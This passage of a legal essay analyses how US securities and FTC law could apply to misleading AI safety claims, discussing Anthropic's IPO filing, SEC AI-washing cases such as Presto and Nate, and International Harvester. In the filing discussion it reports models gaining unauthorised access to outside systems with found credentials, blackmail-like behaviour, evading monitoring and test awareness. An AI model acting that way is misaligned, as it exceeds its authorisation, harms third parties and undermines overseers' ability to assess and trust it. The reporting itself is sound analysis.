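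Evaluation logs matter because they can show how many times the staff ran a test, what changed between runs and who opened the results before publication. Similar internal reports helped the investors in the Cruise case. But the 1995 law also normally stops investors from demanding documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. The logs therefore help most at trial, and investors need a former employee, an outside evaluator or a leak to get that far. Logs can also clear a developer by showing that it fixed a real fault before the second round.

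Anthropic's models increasingly perform the company's research, "including our safety research", according to its registration statement, as quoted by Nolan. If a model runs the tests, summarises them and omits a failure, perhaps no human at the company knows about it. No court appears to have decided such a case. Investors would probably have to argue that managers were reckless to publish a summary that nobody had checked against the logs. This argument would be easier to make if the managers knew that earlier summaries had been unreliable.

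None of this matters under section 11, where investors don't need to find out who read what. Section 17(a)(2) requires more proof of fault than section 11 but less than Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that this clause does not require scienter, so the SEC only has to show that a company was careless in using a misleading statement to raise money. That standard suits a case like the missing first round of tests, where the SEC might easily prove that nobody checked the announcement but struggle to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

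### Warning of a danger that has already happened

Even a warning in a filing's risk factors can mislead investors, because a reader who sees "our safeguards could fail" may well assume that they haven't failed yet.

In March 2018, Google discovered that a software fault had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, to outside app developers for about three years. Investors alleged that legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosing the fault would attract regulators, and that senior executives decided not to disclose it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its risk factors that privacy failures *could* harm the business. In its next two quarterly reports, it said that those risk factors had not materially changed.

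The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that warning only of future risks can mislead investors if one of those risks has already occurred. It made no difference that Google had fixed the fault before it filed the reports, because the damage to its reputation was still to come. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned in an annual report that improper access to users' data could harm its business. Investors alleged that it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained users' data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which hadn't yet happened. The court held, with one judge dissenting on this point, that the warning could mislead because the improper access had already occurred,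 whether or not Facebook knew of any harm from it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on the question.

Other courts are more lenient toward companies. In 2015, in an opinion it did not designate as binding precedent, the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar claim against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC. Yum had warned of food safety risks after some chicken from its Chinese suppliers had failed tests for drug residues. The court reasoned that a warning about the future does not describe the present. Engelmayer also dismissed the SEC's challenge to SolarWinds' risk factors. He thought that the company had described the danger of an attack starkly enough, and that it did not have to revise the warning because of two earlier incidents at customers.

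The Ninth Circuit's approach makes more sense for AI, because the most important information in a statement about risk is often whether the risk has already occurred. An investor would react very differently to "our models could evade monitoring" and "one of our models evaded monitoring in May". But the rule can't require a company to list every small failure, only the material ones. A model that told one tester a minor lie has technically "deceived a human", but investors would learn little from being told so.

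### Predictions and the safe harbour

The 1995 law also gives companies a safe harbour, which protects them from private suits over forward-looking statements such as plans and forecasts. A company can use it if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. Without adequate warnings, the company is still protected unless the investors prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, rather than just being reckless about whether it was true.

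The safe harbour may cover "We will test every new model for biological risks", because the statement is about the future. It does not cover "We test every new model for biological risks", which describes current practice, even if the next sentence is a forecast. Generic warnings give a company little protection, and it can't rely on a warning that something may go wrong if it knows that the problem has already occurred.

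Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour, since investors know less about a company that has never reported to the public. It also limited the safe harbour to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so a private developer can't use it. In an offering, a company can still invoke an older judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings may neutralise an optimistic forecast. The same promise about future safety testing therefore has less protection in the registration statement than in a quarterly report six months later.

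### Why the price has to fall

The investors in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) alleged that Dura had misled them about the prospects of an asthma device and that they had overpaid for their shares as a result. The Supreme Court unanimously held that overpaying was not enough, because at the moment of purchase the buyer owns a share that can be resold at the same inflated price. A private plaintiff under Rule 10b-5 must show that the misstatement later caused an actual loss, normally because the truth came out and the price fell.

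Investors in the $500 billion developer from the previous section put the chance of an accident that would halve its value at 2%, but they would put it at 6% if they knew about its unpublished test. Someone who pays $100 for one of its shares has overpaid by roughly $2.

If the buyer resells the share before anyone learns of the test, the next buyer overpays instead, and the first loses nothing. If a newspaper reports the test and the price falls to $98, the buyer has a straightforward $2 loss. If the accident happens first, the share may fall to $50. The buyer will argue that the hidden danger caused the whole fall, and the company will reply that its silence added only $2 to the price, since everyone knew an accident was possible. Courts differ in how they measure such losses.

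But even with the worse test result, there is a 94% chance that no accident happens. If the test also stays secret, the price never falls because of it, and no private investor has a case, no matter how serious the risk was or how deliberately the company hid it. Investors must also sue within five years of the violation, so they may be unable to sue over a danger that takes ten years to emerge. The SEC doesn't have to prove a loss, so it could act on the hidden test alone if it found out about it.

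Under section 11, the company has to prove that the misstatement or omission did not cause the fall in share price. If investors paid $80 in the offering and the shares are worth $60 when they sue, the starting point for damages is $20 a share. If the company proves that $15 of the fall came from a general slump in technology stocks, the investors recover $5 a share. A buyer whose shares are worth more than they cost has no loss to claim.

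### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. The public version followed in October. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that uses this procedure must publish its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Investors' lawyers can therefore compare the drafts to see whether the company softened any safety warnings.

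The October version was not the final one either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) has standard wording that delays the document's effective date until a later amendment. Section 11 applies to registration statements that were misleading when they took effect, so the passages below matter under section 11 only if they, or similar ones, remained in the final version.

Anthropic acknowledges some of its past failures as facts. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic also says that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. These admissions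 make an *Alphabet* claim over the same events difficult, because readers know the danger is not hypothetical.

According to Mills, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is a factual claim about the results of an investigation, so it would be false if the investigators had found such evidence. The company could then be liable even if nobody had told the people who drafted the filing. Nothing in the public record suggests that the investigators found any. A single internal log could probably matter more to this claim than to any other safety statement that journalists have quoted from the filing.

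Other passages use "could" and "may". Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Nolan reports a second warning, that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If Anthropic's own researchers had already concluded that this ability had declined badly, the second warning would resemble those in *Alphabet* and *Facebook*.

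Anthropic had a good answer to this in an earlier draft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quotes a passage from September in which the company warned that models' possible awareness of testing "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Because the verb is in the present tense, a reader learns that the problem already exists. Anyone who looked for METR's criticism of Anthropic's methods, published six days before the October filing, could also learn that outsiders doubted whether the company could detect severe misalignment.

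The filing's passage on human extinction is harder to attack than it looks. Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces the passage in full. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice". That phrasing matters legally because Anthropic asserts only that people have raised concerns, which is plainly true, and gives no estimate of its own.

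An investor could object that "within our organization" suggests a few worried employees, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But Amodei gave that estimate publicly, and Nolan cited it in an article about the filing. It would be hard to persuade a judge that Anthropic had hidden it. (If the estimate turned out to be justified in the worst way, loss causation would be the least of the plaintiff's problems.)

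Section 11 probably doesn't cover some of the most quotable sentences. In their letter to shareholders, Anthropic's founders call the company a "deeply values-driven organization", which is close to pure puffery. The sentence "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment", which Ortutay quotes, is an opinion about what companies ought to do. Anthropic did not disclose in the September draft how much it spends on safety research, according to The Straits Times. It had separately said that safety work received about 6% of its research computing power during one sampled week in July. An investor might think 6% is low for a company that advertises its caution, but a general belief in investing doesn't imply any particular amount. The figure would have mattered more if Anthropic had written "We devote a large share of our research to safety".

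Lansing says companies are "legally bound to tell the whole truth" in filings like this. That overstates the law, since a company can leave out a worrying test result that threatens neither the business nor the accuracy of any sentence in the filing. Anthropic also gives investors a reason why a developer might prefer to leave such results out, warning that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it "compared to less transparent competitors".

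As of early December 2026, no investor appears to have sued over the safety statements in the filing. The outer deadline for a section 11 suit is three years after the offering, but most of the people who can bring one may have bought in the first few months. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that section 11 plaintiffs must have bought shares issued under the misleading registration statement. Early investors and employees usually agree not to sell for a while after an offering. Once they start selling, their older, unregistered shares mix with the registered ones, so buyers on the exchange can rarely prove which kind they got. An investor who buys Anthropic shares in 2028 and then learns of a hidden failure will probably have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter.

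### Where the other developers stand

OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, as AFP reported in *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta develops its models itself.

| Developer | Shares that investors can buy | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 | Safe harbour for forecasts |
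| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its own, listed since November 2026 | Covers the registration statement | Covers all its public statements to investors | Only for statements made outside the offering |
| OpenAI | Its own, in private sales | Not until it goes public | Applies, but buyers must prove that they relied on the statement | None |
| xAI | SpaceX's, listed since June 2026 | Covers SpaceX's registration statement | Applies to buyers of SpaceX shares | Only for statements made outside the offering |
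| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's, listed since 2004 | Only for new registered offerings | Applies to buyers of Alphabet shares | Available |
| Meta | Its own, listed since 2012 | Only for new registered offerings | Applies | Available |

A failed safety test is less likely to be material when the AI developer is part of a larger company. To be material, a failure at xAI would have to matter to investors in a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, and one at Google DeepMind would have to matter to investors in Alphabet as a whole. The same test result could therefore be material at Anthropic and immaterial at Google.

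A company might also try to keep investors out of court by requiring shareholders, in its charter or bylaws, to take securities claims to private arbitration. In September 2025, the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a company's public offering because of such a clause. These clauses usually make investors bring their claims one at a time, and few people would pay lawyers and expert witnesses to recover a few hundred dollars. Arbitration also rarely produces a public ruling or makes internal test records public.

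Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both Delaware corporations. Delaware amended its corporate law in 2025, and lawyers widely read the amendment as preventing arbitration clauses in charters and bylaws from blocking shareholders' federal securities suits. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware rule doesn't protect its shareholders. Anyone planning a class action over xAI's safety claims would first have to check SpaceX's charter and bylaws for an arbitration clause, which could stop a class action but would not bind the SEC.

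## The SEC's AI-washing cases

Unlike private investors, the SEC can act on a misleading safety claim before anyone has lost money, but it doesn't appear to have sued an AI developer over such a claim yet. Its AI cases so far concern AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do.

The SEC brought its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024, against small investment advisers. Delphia told clients that its machine learning could pick out the next big companies and trends. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither had built the AI it promised, according to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024). Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) explains that the SEC charged both firms under the Investment Advisers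 Act, which governs what advisers tell their clients. The SEC (2024) announced that the firms would pay a combined $400,000.

The table lists the main cases since then.

| Case | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Law | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia (March 2024) | AI picked its investments | It had not built the AI | Investment Advisers Act | Settled; $225,000 penalty |
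| Global Predictions (March 2024) | It gave "AI-driven forecasts" | It had not built the AI | Investment Advisers Act | Settled; $175,000 penalty |
| Ilit Raz, founder of Joonko (June 2024) | Large companies used its AI recruiting tool | She invented customers and revenue | Section 17(a), Rule 10b-5 | SEC sought penalties and a ban on running public companies; prosecutors also charged her |
| Paul Roberts, chief executive of Kubient (September 2024) | Its AI stopped far more advertising fraud than rival products | The company had analysed no actual data | Securities fraud rules; lying to auditors | Pleaded guilty in the criminal case; a year and a day in prison |
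| Rimar Capital (October 2024) | AI ran its automated trading | The claim was false | Investment Advisers Act and securities fraud rules | Settled; $310,000 in penalties |
| Presto Automation (January 2025) | Its own AI took restaurant orders without human help | It used another company's AI, and later relied heavily on people | Section 17(a)(2), reporting rules | Settled; no penalty |
| Albert Saniger, founder of Nate (April 2025) | AI completed purchases in a shopping app | Workers completed nearly all of them by hand | Section 17(a), Rule 10b-5 | Pending; pleaded not guilty to parallel criminal charges |
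| Nathan Fuller (May 2026) | AI bots would earn huge profits from crypto trading | He spent much of the money on himself | Section 17(a), Rule 10b-5, registration rules | Default judgment |
| GenesisAI and its founder (August 2026) | It had a waiting list and expected up to $250 million in revenue | It had no waiting list and no reasonable basis for the forecast | Section 17(a)(2) | Settled; founder pays a $50,000 penalty and returns $50,000 plus interest |

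In some of these cases, AI was little more than a sales pitch. The SEC accused Fuller of taking about $12.3 million from 150 investors. The news site AiSeek (2026) reported that a Texas court ordered him in November to return $6.45 million and pay an equal penalty, plus interest. He had not contested the case, so the court never tested the evidence. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit over a crypto platform whose AI trading signals, the SEC says, never existed.

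### Presto: a rate that counted only some of the humans

Presto sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The company went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company. It settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in use ran on speech recognition technology owned by a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology". The SEC found this misleading because investors would think Presto had developed the system itself. One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC considered this inadequate because the release did not make clear that Hi Auto supplied the AI in all the units.

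Presto then introduced its own version. In five registration statements, it falsely claimed that Presto Voice was "eliminating human order taking". For every order, the software turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker abroad, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.

Presto had made the same claim about the Hi Auto units. The SEC found that Presto lacked an adequate basis for this claim, because the company didn't know in detail what Hi Auto's technology could do or how much human help it needed. The SEC did not find the claim false. An AI developer that repeats a contractor's safety result without understanding how the contractor got it could face the same criticism.

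The closest parallel to selective safety reporting is Presto's "non-intervention" rate, which the company reported as more than 95%. Presto counted an intervention only when restaurant staff stepped in. If a worker in Manila typed in the whole order, Presto still counted it as an order without intervention. A number can be accurate under such a definition and still mislead nearly everyone who reads it. An analyst who covered Presto's shares had assumed that any human help counted as an intervention.

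In October 2022, a Presto executive warned colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained the rate only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, when it also disclosed that its own technology averaged 85% on this measure and reached 95% at only some restaurants.

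The SEC charged Presto under section 17(a)(2), for which negligence is enough, although with messages like these it might have tried to prove scienter. That clause also requires a company to have obtained money through the misleading statement, and Presto had received about $59 million from two private share sales. The SEC imposed no penalty after considering Presto's poor finances, its cooperation and its corrections. Since the two sides negotiated the order, it doesn't show what the SEC could have proved at trial.

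The SEC also found that Presto lacked an established process for checking its filings, which SEC rules require listed companies to have. Those rules don't cover a system card on a website. But if a listed developer must discuss a safety test in its annual report, it needs a procedure for getting the relevant facts to the people who write the report.

### Saniger: the case that may reach a jury

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retailer's website. The SEC (2025) alleges that its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI did this "without human intervention". Contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere allegedly entered the orders by hand. In June 2021, an employee allegedly confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month, Nate closed a $34 million funding round and Saniger sold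 $3 million of his own shares.

Saniger also allegedly kept engineers on standby during product demonstrations so that test purchases would go through, and allegedly gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors so that they would promptly complete those investors' later orders by hand. A developer that gave outside safety testers a more cautious model than the one it released to the public would be doing something similar. The SEC has charged Saniger under all three clauses of Rule 10b-5, including the two on fraudulent schemes and practices, so its case doesn't depend entirely on what he said.

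Most of these allegations describe lies, but one exchange is closer to a half-truth. In February 2020, an investor asked Saniger for the app's failure rate "today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". He answered that success ranged from 93% to 97%, looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming that Nate's users represented the whole world. His lawyers could argue that he gave an estimate and stated its assumptions. The SEC will presumably answer that the investor had asked about the present, when people were processing virtually every order.

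Federal prosecutors in New York have also charged Saniger criminally (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). He pleaded not guilty and is allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for November 5. The SEC's suit started slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. Neither case appears to have gone to trial.

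The law firm Quinn Emanuel considers this the first AI-disclosure case to head towards trial rather than a settlement. In *The First Real Test* (2026), it argues that a verdict would either validate the SEC's approach or expose its limits. That may be too much to expect of one verdict. If a jury convicts Saniger for saying that software was doing work he knew people were doing, the verdict will reveal little about how the law treats statements that are literally true. A judge's ruling on the 93% answer would be more useful because it would show how far stated assumptions can protect a misleading number.

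### Mostly lies, and nothing about safety

Seven of the nine cases in the table rest mainly on plain falsehoods, such as claims about customers who did not exist, which the SEC could challenge without a theory of half-truths. Its enforcement chief at the time called the Joonko case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords".

Presto and GenesisAI are mixed cases, involving both false statements and omissions. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors for a marketplace for AI products. It told them that it had a waiting list of customers, which did not exist, and that the company was worth more than $200 million. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the valuation came from the founder's subjective estimates, and the company did not disclose this. The valuation therefore resembles the opinions in *Omnicare*, which readers assume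 have a sounder basis than the speaker had. The SEC alleged only negligence, and the defendants settled without admitting the allegations.

In every case in the table, the defendant exaggerated what a product could do or how well a business was doing. No case rests on half-truths alone, and none concerns the danger an AI system poses to users or others. The SEC has brought cases over safety statements, most prominently in its Boeing order, but none of them involved AI.

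This may reflect how the SEC chooses cases more than the limits of the law. A regulator with a limited budget will prefer to sue a defendant who invented customers over one who chose a flattering test. The defendants were mostly small firms or their founders, and several of the businesses had collapsed or were in serious trouble by the time the SEC acted. A large developer with good lawyers would be more likely to fight the case.

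### Why private suits often fail

Private investors have also brought AI cases, and more of them concern large companies. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities class actions, counted 16 new AI-related suits in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and 7 in 2023.

Judges dismiss many of these complaints for the same reasons that investors lost in GitLab and Tesla. The statements are too vague, or the investors can't say exactly what was untrue or who knew it. The SEC has an advantage because it can demand a company's internal messages before it files a case. A private investor who suspected that Presto's rate was misleading would have needed an insider to pass on the message about AI doing none of the work, much as the GigaCloud investors needed former employees.

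Most of the AI suits discussed so far allege that a company overstated its technology's abilities. A smaller group alleges that a company understated a risk, often one to its own business, such as a website losing visitors to AI search. Claims that a company hid a danger to the public are rarer, and the clearest example is the suit over Cruise's account of its 2023 crash. Investors usually discover that an ability was exaggerated when sales disappoint, but they may never discover that a danger was understated unless there is an accident or a leak.

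### What the SEC says it will pursue

The SEC still treats AI washing as fraud, but it now brings fewer cases overall. In April 2026, it announced that it had brought 456 enforcement actions in the year to September 2025, reportedly the fewest in about 20 years, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), Chairman Paul Atkins said that the SEC had "put a stop to regulation by enforcement" and was concentrating on its core mission.

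In the same announcement, the SEC reaffirmed its commitment to tackling AI washing and cited the Saniger case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. The agency also cited charges against a drug company executive over allegedly misleading statements about clinical trial results. Such results are closer to an AI developer's safety tests than anything in the Nate case.

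Gibson Dunn compiled a list of core priorities from the speeches of three successive SEC enforcement chiefs. The list includes fraud in selling securities and in company disclosures, which would cover a misleading safety claim, though AI itself isn't on it. Donahue reviewed the SEC's statements from 2025 and found a consistent message that AI needs no new principles of investor protection.

A careless omission from a safety report probably ranks low among these priorities. Sam Waldon, then the acting enforcement chief, said in March 2026 that the SEC was not looking for cases where a company makes "an honest mistake" and then fixes it, improves its controls and helps the investors it harmed. Gibson Dunn also notes that cases over cybersecurity disclosures, such as the one against SolarWinds, were absent from the 2025 results. But the GenesisAI case shows that the SEC still brings negligence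 cases, at least when a company has raised money from thousands of ordinary people.

In May 2026, the SEC also ended a 1972 policy that barred defendants who settled from publicly denying the allegations. The public would therefore learn less from a settlement over a developer's safety claims, because the developer could now settle and still say it had done nothing wrong.

### Would a safety case need new law?

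Quinn Emanuel argues that the SEC "is not writing new law" in its AI cases. It compares them to the cases against Theranos and Nikola, a truck maker whose promotional video showed a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In each case, the firm argues, what the company claimed about its technology differed from what the technology did. A case about AI safety claims would fit this pattern if a developer claimed that its filters blocked 99% of dangerous requests but had counted only the requests the filters were designed to catch. The 99% figure would be misleading in the same way as Presto's "non-intervention" rate.

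A sceptic could answer that the SEC has so far brought easy cases. Investigators could establish who typed in Presto's orders, but they have no comparable way to check "we believe the risk is low". Researchers disagree about what the tests prove, and if no accident follows, the developer will say that it was right. Even a serious accident wouldn't prove the developer wrong, since an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens. Materiality would also be harder to prove. Nate's investors learned that they had paid for a product that didn't work, while a model with a hidden danger may work well and sell widely.

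Both arguments seem right, but about different kinds of claims. Specific claims about test results need no new law, and some safety claims are even easier to disprove than claims of ability. If a developer writes that its model *cannot* help a beginner make a dangerous virus, one careful demonstration that it can would disprove the claim. The sceptic is right about overall judgements of risk, which the SEC would probably fail to prove wrong.

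The SEC wouldn't have to prove that, though. Under *Omnicare*, it could argue that the developer misled investors about the basis for its judgement, and the best evidence would be internal warnings like those at Presto. The first defendant could plausibly be a developer that used a safety figure to raise money after its staff had warned in writing that the figure would mislead readers.

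## The FTC's rules on deception and proof of claims

The SEC has not yet acted on AI safety claims, and most people who read one own no shares in the developer. But section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, protects them as customers. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and often it doesn't have to prove the claim was false, because it can win by showing that the company lacked good evidence for it.

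### Likely to mislead, reasonable consumer, material

The FTC explained its approach to deception in an October 1983 letter to a congressional committee. The letter is now known as the Deception Policy Statement. The FTC (1983) drew three elements of deception from past decisions. First, a company must have made a representation or omission, or engaged in a practice, that is likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect which products consumers buy or how they use them.

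Because "likely" is enough, the FTC doesn't have to show that the company actually deceived anyone. It judges the overall impression of an advertisement, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Listerine mouthwash labels printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line recommending it for colds and sore throats. The FTC found that buyers would read the two together to mean that Listerine could cure or prevent colds. A developer could similarly imply that it had tested its product's safety for children by printing "passed 400 safety tests" beside a photograph of a child doing homework, even if none of the tests involved children.

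Accurate information elsewhere often won't correct a misleading impression, because some consumers read only the headline and few read the fine print. A company that attracts customers with a misleading claim may break the law even if they learn the truth before paying. This rule is stricter than securities law, where courts expect investors to look for relevant information. A developer that reported a failed test on page 140 of a system card might have a defence against shareholders, but would be unlikely to have one against parents who saw only "tested for safety" in an app store.

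A claim can be deceptive under the FTC's rules if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, but the FTC doesn't protect people from every misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a sentence has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. For example, some readers would take "the model passed our biosecurity tests" to mean that it passed on the first attempt, while others would take it to mean that it passed eventually. If the model failed at first, the first reading would be false, and that could be enough for the FTC to find the claim deceptive.

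When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. For example, it judges advertising to the terminally ill by its effect on them, and drug advertising to doctors by what doctors know.

The FTC treats opinions much as the Supreme Court did in *Omnicare*. But it generally regards expert opinions as statements of fact, because consumers can normally rely on an expert. A developer is an expert on its own model, so it may gain little by writing "we *believe* our chatbot is safe for teenagers". The FTC also doesn't challenge puffery if ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. It rejected a puffery defence from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the company's other exaggerations more believable.

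Materiality is much easier to prove in an FTC case than in an investor's case. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims or omissions that significantly involve health or safety, though a company can offer evidence to the contrary. A danger to users can matter to them even if it would never move the developer's share price. The FTC also accepts consumers' preferences without judging whether they are well founded, so a risk that experts consider tiny is material if parents would reject a chatbot over it.

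The FTC doesn't require separate proof of injury, because people who would have chosen differently if they hadn't been deceived have probably been harmed. It calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept".

The FTC said it would examine a case closely before suing if the product was cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because sellers of such products depend on repeat customers and have little reason to lie. With AI safety, the situation is close to the opposite. A parent can tell in ten minutes whether a chatbot explains fractions well, but not whether it will encourage self-harm in one conversation out of ten thousand.

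### International Harvester: the danger in the fuel tank

The leading decision on omissions is the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), in which the company had kept quiet about a danger in its tractors. It had made about 1.3 million gasoline-powered tractors since 1939, with the fuel tank above and behind the engine, where the fuel could become hot enough to boil. If a farmer then loosened the cap, the sudden drop in pressure could shoot gasoline upwards, 20 feet high in one of the company's tests, and the engine could ignite it. The FTC had evidence of more than 90 such incidents, including 12 with significant burn injuries, one of them fatal.

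The company knew about a pattern of accidents by 1955. In 1958, it described the danger in a bulletin to dealers, who generally didn't pass bulletins on to customers. From 1963, its manuals for new tractors told drivers not to remove the cap while the engine was hot or running, but didn't mention geysers. It didn't explain the danger to customers directly until 1980, when it wrote to some 630,000 of them and offered a free replacement cap.

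An FTC judge found the long silence both deceptive and unfair. On appeal, a majority of the commissioners agreed that it was unfair but not that it was deceptive.

Under the FTC's rules, an omission can be deceptive in two ways. One is the half-truth. The FTC challenged advertisements for Geritol, a tonic, that promised relief from tiredness without mentioning that most tired people don't lack the vitamins and iron it contains. The other is silence that implies something false. A shop that sells a rebuilt television tube without saying so implies that it is new. Anyone who puts a product on sale also implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose and free of gross safety hazards.

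A pure omission is neither of these, and the FTC gave two reasons for not treating it as deceptive. First, consumers can be mistaken about almost anything. Some may want to know how much sodium is in canned beans or whether the canner trades with Chile, but a company that had to correct every possible mistake would bury the useful information. Second, a company that makes a claim presumably expects it to influence buyers, while silence may not reflect any decision. The FTC therefore couldn't assume that forcing companies to speak would do more good than harm.

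International Harvester might still have implied that its tractors had no gross safety hazards. The majority thought this implied claim was true enough, since 12 injuries among 1.3 million tractors over more than 40 years is about one for every 108,000 tractors. The dissent objected that by counting accidents, the majority was in effect requiring proof of harm when the legal test is risk. The majority answered that after four decades, the accident rate was the best available measure of risk.

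That answer won't work for an AI model released last week. The majority said that without such experience, the FTC would assess risk from the best indirect evidence available. For a new model, that evidence would mostly be test results, including any the developer left out. If the results showed a common and serious danger to users, offering the model for sale could itself be deceptive, even if the developer had never mentioned safety.

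### When silence is unfair

To find a practice unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC set out this test in its 1980 *Commission Statement of Policy on the Scope of the Consumer Unfairness Jurisdiction*, and Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994.

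The burns were rare but severe enough to count as substantial injury. The 1980 warning campaign cost about $2.8 million, which the FTC considered modest compared with the injuries a warning could have prevented. It also thought a clear warning in the manual might have been enough. It acknowledged, however, that a company forced to disclose one fact may volunteer fewer others. An AI developer could make the same point about system cards.

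It was harder to decide whether farmers could have avoided the injuries, because they only had to leave the cap on. But high pressure in the tank could make the engine sputter as if it were running out of fuel, so farmers opened the tank to check the fuel. International Harvester's engineers routinely took the caps off during tests. One farmer testified that he had never imagined a geyser. The FTC concluded that people can't reasonably avoid a danger if they know the safety rule but not the consequences of breaking it.

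Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but like the old tractor manual, it contains little useful information. If a developer knows that its safeguards tend to fail in long conversations about suicide, such a notice probably doesn't give users a reasonable chance to avoid the harm.

The FTC issued no order against International Harvester, which had already warned its customers and had switched to diesel engines.

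The decision draws the same line between half-truths and pure omissions that *Macquarie* later drew for investors. But the FTC can still try to prove that a pure omission is unfair, so a developer that publishes nothing about safety is more exposed to liability under consumer law than under Rule 10b-5(b).

The FTC would have to prove more, though, because it can't presume that the benefits of disclosure outweigh its burdens. Its 1980 policy also excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms" and most purely emotional ones. A small chance of a catastrophe could count as a significant risk of concrete harm, but a developer would surely call it speculative. The injured people don't have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld an unfairness finding against a company whose software let fraudsters create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts.

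### Evidence before the claim

The FTC also requires substantiation for objective claims: an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. In the Deception Policy Statement, the FTC explained that most objective claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them. If it doesn't, consumers are misled about the evidence, even if the claim about the product is true. This reasoning resembles that in *Omnicare*.

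Suppose a developer guesses that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and puts the figure on its website. A month later, it tests the filter for the first time and gets 99.2%. The claim was accurate all along, but it was still deceptive when published because the developer had only guessed at the figure.

How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. In *POM Wonderful, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), Judge Srinivasan explained the FTC's categories of claims, writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

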